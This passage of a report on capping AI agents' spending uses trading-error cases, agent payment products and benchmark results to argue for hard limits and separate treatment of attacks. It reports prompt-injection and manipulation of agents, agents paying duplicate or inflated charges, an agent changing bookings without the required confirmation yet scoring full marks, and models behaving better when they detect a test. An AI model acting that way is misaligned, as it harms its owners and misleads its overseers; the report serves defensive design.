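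Power Peg had originally stopped sending child orders once they filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares, and it never retested Power Peg. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, the server kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74 companies, and would have to buy them back.

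Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the system kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. During the search, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

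Knight also had several limits and controls, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Limit or control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| $2 million position limit on the "33 Account", where the unwanted trades collected | Knight had not linked it to any automatic control |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders still waiting to trade, and no firm-wide threshold could block orders |
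| Monitoring screen | It showed positions only after the trades, without the limits or any alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy |
| Cap on order prices, 9.5% from the best market price | It did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, such as these 212 |
| Automatic shutdown at a set loss | It covered only some strategies in one trading group |
| Checks on orders before they reached SMARS | The fault was inside SMARS |

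The 33 Account was a good place for a limit because it held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an open customer order, so a large balance suggested a fault. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. A firm could similarly cap the total an agent pays out without a matching staff request or invoice, and have software stop the agent when it reaches the cap.

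Knight's reviews had missed the gap. Its first assessment under the rule mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate price quotes, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule.

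### Stopping at a stated loss

A stop-loss threshold halts trading once losses reach a set amount. As an illustration, suppose Knight had applied one to the whole firm, and that its losses grew at a constant rate r. Then r is $460 million / 45, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the threshold is S and trading continues for d minutes after the firm reaches it,

final loss = S + r × d.

| Firm-wide stop at a loss of | Time to reach it | Saved if trading stops at once | Saved if stopping takes five minutes |
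|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6 seconds | $459 million | $408 million |
| $10 million | 59 seconds | $450 million | $399 million |
| $50 million | 4.9 minutes | $410 million | $359 million |
| $100 million | 9.8 minutes | $360 million | $309 million |

In this example, a five-minute delay adds about $51 million to the loss, while raising the threshold from $1 million to $10 million adds only $9 million. Knight could therefore have set the threshold well above its ordinary daily losses and still avoided most of the damage, as long as software enforced it. A very low threshold would have lost Knight business. If ordinary price changes produced a $1 million loss one morning a week, a $1 million stop would halt trading every week.

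The actual losses grew unevenly. Partway through, Knight removed the new code from seven servers, which sent more orders to Power Peg, and its own trading moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

The $460 million is also what Knight eventually lost on the positions. A loss is realized only when a firm closes a position, so a stop that counted only realized losses might not have triggered during the 45 minutes. The stop would also have had to count losses on open positions, based on current share prices. Even then, Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought. At the constant rate, a $10 million loss corresponds to about $145 million of unwanted positions, which could have lost more before Knight closed them.

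A limit on the positions themselves would have taken effect sooner. The positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average. At that rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second.

A firm can use a stop-loss threshold when an agent's losses appear immediately. The runaway accounting agent described earlier spent about $50,000 in under an hour, so a stop at $1,000 would have halted it in little more than a minute if it spent at a steady rate. With a purchasing agent, the firm may not learn that an order was wrong until weeks later, when a seller refuses a refund. A limit on total spending works better for that agent because the firm knows the amount as soon as the agent pays.

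### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London broker, a person made the initial error, and automatic controls stopped most of it. Two UK regulators investigated: the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give largely the same account.

On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to about $446 billion, although both regulators put the total at $444 billion. The software split it into 349 orders, one for each stock.

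The trader checked the value in a field that depended on a price feed, but the feed was not working, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. That looked close enough to the intended amount. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
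| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The first four rows imply that $26 billion was left, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the value of the shares Citigroup sold, so the last figure may exclude completed sales.

Those sales took about 14 minutes. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's overall position was wrong, and canceled the basket at 9:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

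The loss could have been much larger, but the trading algorithm was spreading the orders over the rest of the day. By the time the trader canceled them, the algorithm had sold only 0.7% of the $189 billion it had received. The schedule acted as a velocity limit, although that was not its purpose. A firm can get the same protection by having an agent pay a large batch of invoices over several hours instead of all at once.

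### Hard blocks and warnings

Citigroup's order system used hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which were warnings a trader could dismiss. The basket triggered 711 messages in a single pop-up window. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were warnings. The window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down to read the others.

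One of those warnings applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. This basket was over 4,000 times that size, but the warning was at the bottom of the list and didn't show the basket's value, because the software lacked the market data to calculate it. A hard block should reject an order when it can't calculate the total, since the missing data may also have caused the mistake. A final confirmation window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

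The warnings may have been easier to ignore because they appeared so often. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk said traders often saw the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that nobody was monitoring whether overrides were appropriate.

The staff who were supposed to watch the trades also failed to respond in time. The usual monitoring desk was on leave. The team covering for it called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not escalate 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the basket.

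Hard blocks can cause losses too. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million cap. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, but did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

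Warnings are useful for orders that are unusual but often legitimate. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends written procedures under which staff record why they released an order and a supervisor separately checks those reasons. At Citigroup, the trader who made the mistake also dismissed the warnings. A warning that goes back to the agent that made the request has the same weakness, so it should go to a person instead. A hard block at a higher amount would limit the damage if that person approves too quickly.

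### Where the threshold stood

Knight's $2 million limit was far below the positions that built up, but it had no effect on trading. Citigroup's hard blocks worked automatically, but some were set far above normal order sizes. One stopped any single order above $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell. The average order in that basket would have been about $166,000.

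Like any per-action cap, the $2 billion block did not limit the total, so 349 orders could have reached $698 billion. Citigroup cut the cap to $250 million three days after the incident, but the same number of orders could still total $87 billion.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the London error. London added the same limit 11 days later. The limit allows the desk's large trades, but if a trader types an extra zero and enters $580 million instead of $58 million, the order will still trigger only warnings.

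Citigroup also added a block on any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading. It already used this block for orders that bypassed its trading algorithms, and the FCA found that it would have stopped the whole basket. Unlike a fixed number of shares, this limit adjusts to each stock. The SEC (2016) fined the broker Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for setting limits too high to be effective. Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 a day, or about 63 days' trading. It had set other limits as high as 25 million shares, which it cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

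A purchasing agent's owner could similarly compare each order with how much of that item the firm normally uses. If an office uses 40 packs of paper a month, a limit of three months' supply would block an order for 40 pallets, even if the agent's dollar cap was high enough to let it buy computers.

A threshold can also become too loose when a temporary increase stays in place. Citigroup suspended trading in a stock if the stock's price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error in 2022. During the error, the 15% trigger suspended only eight of the orders. FINRA still finds brokers that fail to reverse temporary increases or can't show why their thresholds are reasonable. An automatic expiry date on every temporary increase would prevent the failure to reverse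 them.

Citigroup also had trouble controlling who changed its limits. In a separate system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed a cap on value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

A limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a redundant check in its order router, and a software bug disabled the check for duplicate orders as well. Four months later the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock, and it sent more than a million before staff stopped it. Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no alerts because the disabled check could not produce any, and the exchange spotted the problem. An agent's owner can check for this kind of fault by regularly submitting a test payment above the cap and confirming that the software refuses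 it.

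## Agent wallets and cards: limits on offer and payment errors measured

The owner of an AI agent usually relies on limits in a payment product, such as a signed permission, a digital wallet or a card, whereas a broker builds its own order limits. By late 2026 several of these products let the owner set a cap that the agent can't raise, but they leave the amount largely up to the owner.

### A purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

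Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for online authentication. The protocol lets a shop or payment company check what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls these permissions "mandates". An open mandate lists the conditions a purchase must meet, and a closed mandate authorizes one particular purchase.

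In the documentation's main example, an agent buys a pair of limited-edition sneakers while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair of the sneakers from one shop, and the other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the user these conditions. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.
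3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the order, which comes to $199.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that order, one for the goods and one for the $199 payment.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the user's card details, checks the payment against the $200 maximum and the permitted shop. If the payment passes, the provider issues a token that can pay for this order only.
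6. The shop checks the goods against the open mandate, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every model as a possible attacker and leave the checks to ordinary code. The mandate also fixes the product and the quantity, which a dollar cap can't do. A purchasing agent with a mandate for 40 packs of paper couldn't order 40 pallets, because a pallet would have a different product code. If a shop can't tell whether an order meets the conditions, it can ask the user to approve the order directly.

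The cap is weaker if an agent can use the same open mandate twice. Under the specification, the agent's software should not sign a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers and payment networks may also refuse overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. If the agent's software fails and nobody else checks, five $199 orders totaling $995 could pass under one $200 open mandate. A firm should ask its credential provider whether it counts how often an agent has used each mandate.

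For repeat purchases, the user can limit how often the agent pays, how many times, and how much in total. The units could be confused, because the specification gives the per-payment maximum in cents, so $200 is 20000, but its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. Someone who entered 20000 as the budget to mean $200 could authorize $20,000. The Citigroup trader made a similar mistake by typing a dollar value into a box for the number of units. The specification also makes the list of conditions optional, so a firm has to make sure every open mandate includes a cap.

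### An x402 payment through a wallet policy

AP2 can work with ordinary cards, but agents that buy data or software services often pay through x402 on a blockchain. Fireblocks, a company that holds digital assets for businesses, describes how a firm can limit such payments. Suppose the firm sets a cap of $1 per payment and $20 per day, and its agent wants a data file that costs $0.05:

1. The agent requests the file, and the seller's server replies with the price and an address for payment.
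2. The agent checks that its wallet holds enough money.
3. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign the payment, because it doesn't hold the wallet's keys itself.
4. Fireblocks compares the $0.05 with the per-payment cap, adds it to the day's total, and checks the address against a list of approved recipients. It rejects a payment that breaks a rule, and it can send a large one to a person for approval.
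5. If the payment passes, Fireblocks signs it and the seller's payment service settles it on the blockchain.

The agent's own code contains no spending limit. It checks only that the wallet has enough money, so without a policy rule it would pay any price the wallet could cover. The policy rules run at Fireblocks, so they still apply if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

The wallet's balance is a second cap. With a daily limit of $20 and $60 in the wallet, a hijacked agent could empty it in three days. If someone had mistakenly set the daily limit to $2,000, the agent could still take only $60. If the firm refills the wallet automatically, however, the agent could take another $60 after each refill. Fireblocks recommends a small balance, scheduled refills and two approvers for any change to the rules.

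Fireblocks gives $1 or less as an example of a per-payment cap. In one task set by Chen and colleagues, agents bought data at $0.001 an item, so a seller could have charged hundreds of times that price without reaching a $1 cap.

### Agent cards and Walmart's agent profiles

A firm can also give an agent its own card. Mercury, which provides accounts and cards to businesses, launched agent cards in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). Mercury's *Agent cards* explains that a person creates the card and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can read the card number and pay with it, but it can't raise the limit, unfreeze the card or create another agent card.

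Mercury lists no per-purchase cap, so one mistaken order could use up an entire $5,000 monthly limit. A daily limit of $250 would allow more spending over a month but no more than $250 in a single order.

The company is responsible for what its agent buys, as it is for an employee's purchases on a corporate card. It can dispute a charge in the usual way, and Mercury treats theft of the card details by an outsider as fraud. But the company may not get its money back if its own agent makes a bad purchase, so it should assume it could lose the full limit.

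Mercury's general help page, *Changing card limits*, warns that merchants can sometimes process legitimate charges, such as recurring ones, above a card's limit. If these exceptions apply to agent cards, a subscription could push an agent's spending over its cap.

Stripe, a payments company, also offers cards for agents through *Issuing for agents*, where an AI travel agent's card works only at airlines and hotels. Firms can tighten or loosen the limits at any time, or remove them for trusted agents with broad duties. Removing them is risky because an agent with a long clean record can still have a rare fault or be hijacked. Mastercard also offers credentials for agents, with permissions and limits that the user defines.

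Walmart plans to apply limits at the shop itself. In October 2026, it announced Agent Profiles, which were due within a month, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Customers will be able to approve every purchase or let an agent buy up to a limit they set, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026) gives $50 and $100 as example limits and reports that agents will never see the customer's card number.

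The table lists the amounts published for these products, along with those in *APEX*, the research system for paid online services.

| System | Caps | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Per payment, in total, and by number or frequency of payments | $200 per payment, as an example |
| Fireblocks | Per payment, per hour or day, and by wallet balance | $1 or less per payment, as an example |
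| Mercury agent cards | Per day, week or month | None |
| Walmart Agent Profiles | A spending limit, or approval of every purchase | $50 or $100, as examples |
| *APEX* | Per request and per day | $10 per request and $100 a day |

Most of these amounts are illustrations, and none comes with a calculation of possible losses. Fireblocks suggests matching the per-payment cap to a normal payment and the hourly or daily cap to the agent's budget. This method bases the caps on what the agent needs to spend and doesn't account for how much the firm could afford to lose.

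The *APEX* results show that two caps in the same policy can have very different effects. With payment checks but no spending caps, 66.7% of requests succeeded, a rate lowered by test attacks such as forged payment tokens. Adding the caps reduced the rate to 52.8%. The caps blocked 30 more requests and reduced spending by $150, or about $5 per blocked request. The daily cap probably blocked most of these requests, since $5 is well below the $10 per-request cap. *APEX* also accepts requests in the order they arrive, so unimportant purchases in the morning can leave no money for important ones in the afternoon.

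### Dividing a budget between agents

An agent may hand part of a job to a second agent, which also needs money. The current AP2 specification doesn't cover this case. If both agents can check the same $100 budget separately, each may spend the full $100.

*Concordat* prevents this by splitting the budget. An agent with budget b that gives a second agent an allowance x keeps b − x. For example, if the first agent has $100 and gives the second $30, it keeps $70. If the second then gives $10 to a third, the second keeps $20, and the three together still can't spend more than $100.

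Version 0.0.3 broke this guarantee by accepting negative allowances. If an agent with $100 gave another agent −$50, its own budget became $100 − (−$50) = $150. The two budgets still added up to $100, so checking the sum would not have revealed the fault. But the second agent can't spend a negative amount, so the firm's real exposure was $150. To prevent this, software has to check that x is between 0 and b for every handover.

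*Concordat* also stops an agent with a limited budget from giving another agent an unlimited one. But it has no record of what model providers charge, so the firm's own application has to report each cost in dollars. If the application doesn't, the agent can keep spending without reaching its dollar limit.

Splitting a budget can also leave money with agents that don't need it. Suppose five agents each get $20 of a $100 budget, but one needs $30 and the others need $10 each. The job costs only $70, but the first agent stops at $20. The agent in charge could instead give the other four $10 each at the start and keep the remaining $60 in reserve for later requests. An attacker who took over the agent in charge could then direct the whole reserve, but the total loss would still be at most $100.

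A firm can get a similar result by giving each agent a separate wallet, as Fireblocks recommends. An attacker who hijacks one agent then can't reach the others' money. But the firm still has to add up the balances, because ten wallets with $60 each put $600 at risk.

### Payment errors in the Agent Money Benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested how well agents spend money within such budgets. They gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 financial research questions that required live data. The agents made real x402 payments. In the payment tasks, software compared each charge with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

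The payment tasks included 27 on calculation and accounting, 27 on buying data within a budget, and 26 with dishonest sellers. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Budget tasks passed, of 27 | Adversarial tasks passed, of 26 | Tasks with a payment or budget error, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
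| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 7 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 2 | 26 |

Five of the 12 models made no payment or budget errors, and three of those five passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 26.9% of the adversarial ones. Of the 175 failed runs across all models, 119 included a payment or budget error, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as a wrong answer.

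The agents fell for repeat charges most often, in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's list price. Together these two tricks accounted for 79% of the successful scams. Software could catch both by checking each payment against past receipts and the price list, which Chen and colleagues recommend doing before every payment.

One task shows why a budget can't reliably prevent duplicate payments. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked for another $0.001 for a filing they had already bought. Sonnet paid it and finished at $0.013. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and finished at $0.022. Sonnet failed the task although it spent less. A tighter budget of $0.015 would have allowed Sonnet's duplicate payment and blocked Opus's purchase from the other seller.

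An agent can therefore stay within its budget and still be cheated by a seller or buy something nobody authorized. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent buys from a cheaper supplier instead, the purchase falls outside the approval.

The amount spent also doesn't show what the firm got for it. On one research question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same price data, but GLM scored 87 out of 100 and Luna scored zero.

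The budgets also covered only the data, not the cost of running the model. For Claude Fable 5.2, data cost an average of $0.0068 per research question, while running the model cost $2.20. A firm whose agent makes small purchases may therefore need a separate cap on model costs.

These results call for some caution. The researchers work for BlockRun, which has a business interest because it runs the gateway that connected the agents to the models. The sums were tiny, and the simulated sellers shared one wallet. Each model tried each task only once, so a difference of one or two tasks between models means little. The large gaps are more convincing, such as Opus refusing all nine repeat charges it met while Sonnet paid all nine.

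### What an error-free test proves

A model that makes no errors in 80 tasks could still have an error rate above zero. The calculation that So used for accounts with no defaults also gives a 95% upper bound on this rate. For n independent tasks without an error, the bound p is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If there are no errors in 80 trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3.7%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%.

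| Independent tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Opus, which refused all nine repeat charges. That result alone can't rule out that Opus would pay about a quarter of such charges. The 80-task result covers a mix of situations, so it gives much weaker evidence about any one of them.

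The formula also assumes that a firm chose the model before seeing the results. If 12 models all had a true error rate of 3.7%, each would have a 5% chance of making no errors in the test, and there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them made none. Luck is unlikely to explain five clean results, but a firm that picks a model because it made no errors should use a more cautious bound. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/12 in the formula raises the bound from 3.7% to 6.6%.

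The tasks may not be fully independent either. If several use the same trick, a model that recognizes it once will probably recognize it each time, so 80 such tasks give less information than 80 unrelated ones.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to conditions like those in the test. In the *Concordat* experiments, a simulated airline required its agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. With cooperative customers, a standard agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke this rule in 50 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on its violation rate. When the researcher had customers push back on requests to confirm, for example by telling the agent to stop asking, the same agent broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, or 23%.

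Scoring an agent by the final result can also hide its errors. In the first set of runs with pushy customers, the agent changed bookings without permission in 13 tasks, but 8 of those still got full marks because the final bookings were correct. *Concordat* prevented unconfirmed changes by withholding the tools that alter bookings until the customer said "yes".

In real use, an attacker can try many tricks on an agent and repeat whichever one works, while a benchmark's tricks stay the same. But honest sellers may be more common than in the benchmark, which could lower the overall error rate. The bound covers how often errors happen, not how much they cost. A duplicate payment in the benchmark could cost a tenth of a cent, and errors on larger purchases could cost far more. A firm should therefore test its agent with its own suppliers, price ranges and approval rules, and test it again after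 changing the model or its instructions.

### Losses by deployed agents

Three losses mentioned earlier involved agents in actual use. The size of each shows which kind of cap was missing or failed.

| Incident | Loss | Missing or failed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde sent a mistaken tip | $450,000 | A per-action cap below $450,000 |
| An attacker used prompt injection on AIxbt | $100,000 | A cap on total spending below $100,000 |
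| An accounting agent repeated paid software calls | About $50,000 in under an hour | An hourly limit or task budget below $50,000 |

A small wallet balance would have limited the first two losses even if the owners had set no other rules.

Mastercard describes a widely shared video in which someone manipulated a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. The video was a demonstration of the risk rather than a documented loss. A $500 cap on each purchase would have allowed the sale, while a $50 or $100 limit like those in Walmart's examples would have stopped it. Even a $50 limit would let the agent pay $40 for the loaf, and preventing that requires checking the price against what bread normally costs.

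Published cases probably overrepresent large losses, because the press rarely reports small errors such as a duplicate $90 invoice. A firm can learn about smaller losses from its own records. For each bad payment, it can record the amount, the limits the payment stayed within, and how much more the agent spent before someone noticed.

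## A bank-style loss formula for agents, and where it breaks down

A firm that keeps records of its agent's bad payments could use them to estimate future losses, much as card lenders do with defaults. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the lenders' formula for this purpose. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve, but they write in their own names. Lenders multiply the chance of default by the share lost and the exposure. The version for agents is

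expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

### The three factors

The first factor depends on how many steps an agent takes before someone checks its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

With a 0.1% chance per step, the chance over 100 steps is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

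Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that the firm detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that it can then repair it. If a firm notices 80% of bad purchases in time and gets its money back on 75% of those, ψ is 60%, so it loses an average of 40% of the money spent on bad purchases.

Blast radius is how much the agent can reach, in dollars, records, accounts or systems. It includes permissions the agent rarely uses, because an attacker may use them. If an agent normally spends $300 a week but its card allows $2,000, its blast radius is $2,000.

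Suppose a harmful action by a purchasing agent uses up its whole cap, and the firm loses 40% of that money.

| Purchases between reviews | Total cap between reviews | Chance of a harmful action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | 9.5% | $76 |
| 200 | $2,000 | 18.1% | $145 |
| 50 | $2,000 | 4.9% | $39 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 9.5% | $38 |

Reviewing after every 50 purchases instead of every 100 reduces the expected harm per review period about as much as halving the cap does. But it also doubles the number of periods, so the firm's loss over a year falls only if the cap for each period is also smaller. When h is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the chance of harm under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, as the first two rows show, although they write that the chance more than doubles.

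The result is very sensitive to h, which is hard to measure. Even after 80 error-free tests, the upper bound on h is 3.7%, and at that rate the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 98%.

Steps also aren't independent when an agent gets stuck in a loop, as the runaway accounting agent did. A firm using the formula should therefore treat a loop as one harmful event that can cost as much as the total cap.

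### When an attack raises all three factors

Multiplying the average value of each factor gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. An attack can raise all three at once by causing harmful actions, hiding them from the firm and giving the agent access to more systems.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 12-step sessions of a customer-service agent, about 3% of them under attack. The table uses their settings for ordinary financial errors. The last row is a simplified calculation that assumes a harmful action costs $1,000 before any repair or increase in reach.

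| | Normal session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of harm in 12 steps | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| Share of harm not repaired | 15% | 75% |
| Reach, compared with normal | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected loss | $7 | $1,702 |

Weighting the two losses by how often each kind of session occurs gives an average of about $58. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives only $13. In the full simulation, which also included large transfers, the true average loss was $1,775, while treating the factors as independent gave $838. Attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

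A firm can avoid this error by estimating losses separately for normal use and for attacks. For an attack, it can assume that the agent spends its whole cap and that none of the money comes back.

The formula still requires an estimate of how often attacks will succeed, and past rates can be misleading because attackers adapt to a firm's controls. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Nagaraj and Lee suggest considering how much effort each attack would take, since attackers will prefer those that do the most harm for the least effort. In their simulation, an attack that moderately worsened several factors together exceeded every limit on harm, by 1.5 to 2.3 times. Attacks that worsened only one factor often stayed within some of the limits. Testers should therefore look for low-effort attacks that exploit several weaknesses, as well as extreme ones.

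### Harm that a reserve can't undo

Banks hold capital, a reserve that absorbs unusually large losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, partly because their harms share no common unit. An agent might lose money, expose customer records and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no defensible rate for converting one into another. They recommend a separate limit for each kind of harm. The finance department could set the money limit and the security team could set the data limit, but only a senior risk committee or the board could trade one off against the other.

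Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, suggests using fines from data-protection authorities to estimate harm to people's privacy. This gives a firm a dollar figure for its legal risk, but a fine may be a poor measure of what the people affected have lost.

A further objection is that some harm is irreversible. A firm can't recall customer data once a stranger has copied it, however much money it holds in reserve. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only way to protect against such harm is to make the action that causes it impossible.

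Their proof uses expected shortfall. Suppose an irreversible event costs at least $50,000 and happens in 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or $29,500. If the firm can accept only $2,500, no amount of review or repair will be enough, because in the model neither affects these events. The general bound for an event with cost θ and probability p is

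ES(α) ≥ θ × min{1, p / (1 − α)}.

In the simulation, the actual figure was about $148,000, because many of the events cost far more than $50,000.

The proof assumes that a reviewer can't stop the irreversible action before it happens. That is true if people only look at logs afterwards, but escalation lets a person stop an action in advance. The simulation did not use this assumption, and its reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they checked. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of the irreversible actions, the bound falls to 1 − q times its original value. If the $148,000 shrinks in the same way, reviewers would have to block about 98% of these actions to bring it down to $2,500.

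Review can therefore replace prevention in principle, but only if it is very reliable. Reviewers can check a limited number of actions, and even with the most review the simulation allowed, about 0.066% of sessions still had an irreversible event. At that rate, a service that handles a million sessions a year would have about 660 such events a year, and an agent that handles 2,400 would average between one and two.

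Value at risk missed these rare losses. At the 99% level, it fell below the $2,500 limit as the firm added review and repair, but expected shortfall never did.

### Limits the formula still supports

The irreversible event in that simulation was an external transfer, typically of about $80,000. The firm couldn't recover the money, but it could cover the loss from a reserve, as a bank does when a borrower defaults. Purely monetary losses also share a common unit, so neither objection rules out using the formula for them.

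A per-action cap combined with a limit on total spending could also have prevented the transfer. Nagaraj and Lee list limits on blast radius among the controls that don't work against irreversible harm. They are right about data, because an agent limited to 100 records can still leak those 100 permanently. But when the risk is losing money, the firm can set the cap at an amount it is willing to lose.

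The formula is therefore more useful for some limits than for others.

| Action | Can money make good the harm? | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying office supplies | Yes, and the seller may give a refund | Spending caps, using the formula |
| Paying on a blockchain | Yes, but the firm should expect no refund | Spending caps, using the formula with ψ at zero |
| Deleting records that have a tested backup | Mostly, since the main cost is restoring them | A count of records |
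| Sending routine messages to customers | Partly | A count of messages |
| Deleting the only copy of important records | No | A ban |
| Sending confidential customer data to outsiders | No | A ban |

A firm can sometimes convert a money limit into a limit on the number of actions. If restoring a deleted record costs $2 and the firm can tolerate a loss of $1,000, it can let the agent delete up to 500 records between checks. This works only if the backup is complete and the agent can't delete it too.

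A ban can also be narrow. An agent that arranges deliveries may need to read customer addresses, but it doesn't need permission to export the whole customer list. If the firm occasionally needs such an export, an employee can make it.

The formula can help a firm decide whether a higher spending cap is worth the extra expected loss. It gives only an average loss, so the firm still needs a hard maximum.

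### Many agents on one model

Agents that run on the same model can all fail at once, for example after a faulty update or when the same malicious invoice reaches all of them. A firm's losses across many agents may therefore not average out the way a card lender's do across thousands of borrowers.

Suppose a firm has ten agents. Each has a 1% chance of failing in a month, and each failure costs $5,000. The table compares agents that fail independently with agents that always fail together.

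| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly loss | $500 | $500 |
| Chance of any loss in a month | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail in a month | Almost zero | 1% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of months | About $7,200 | $50,000 |

The shared failures are rarer, so the firm will probably go longer before its first loss, but that loss will be ten times as large as a single agent's.

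Real fleets fall in between. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses at the 99% level. With 256 independent agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent. With 256 agents on one model, it fell only to $782 per agent, or about $200,000 for the whole fleet, because adding agents averages out their separate errors but not the ones they share.

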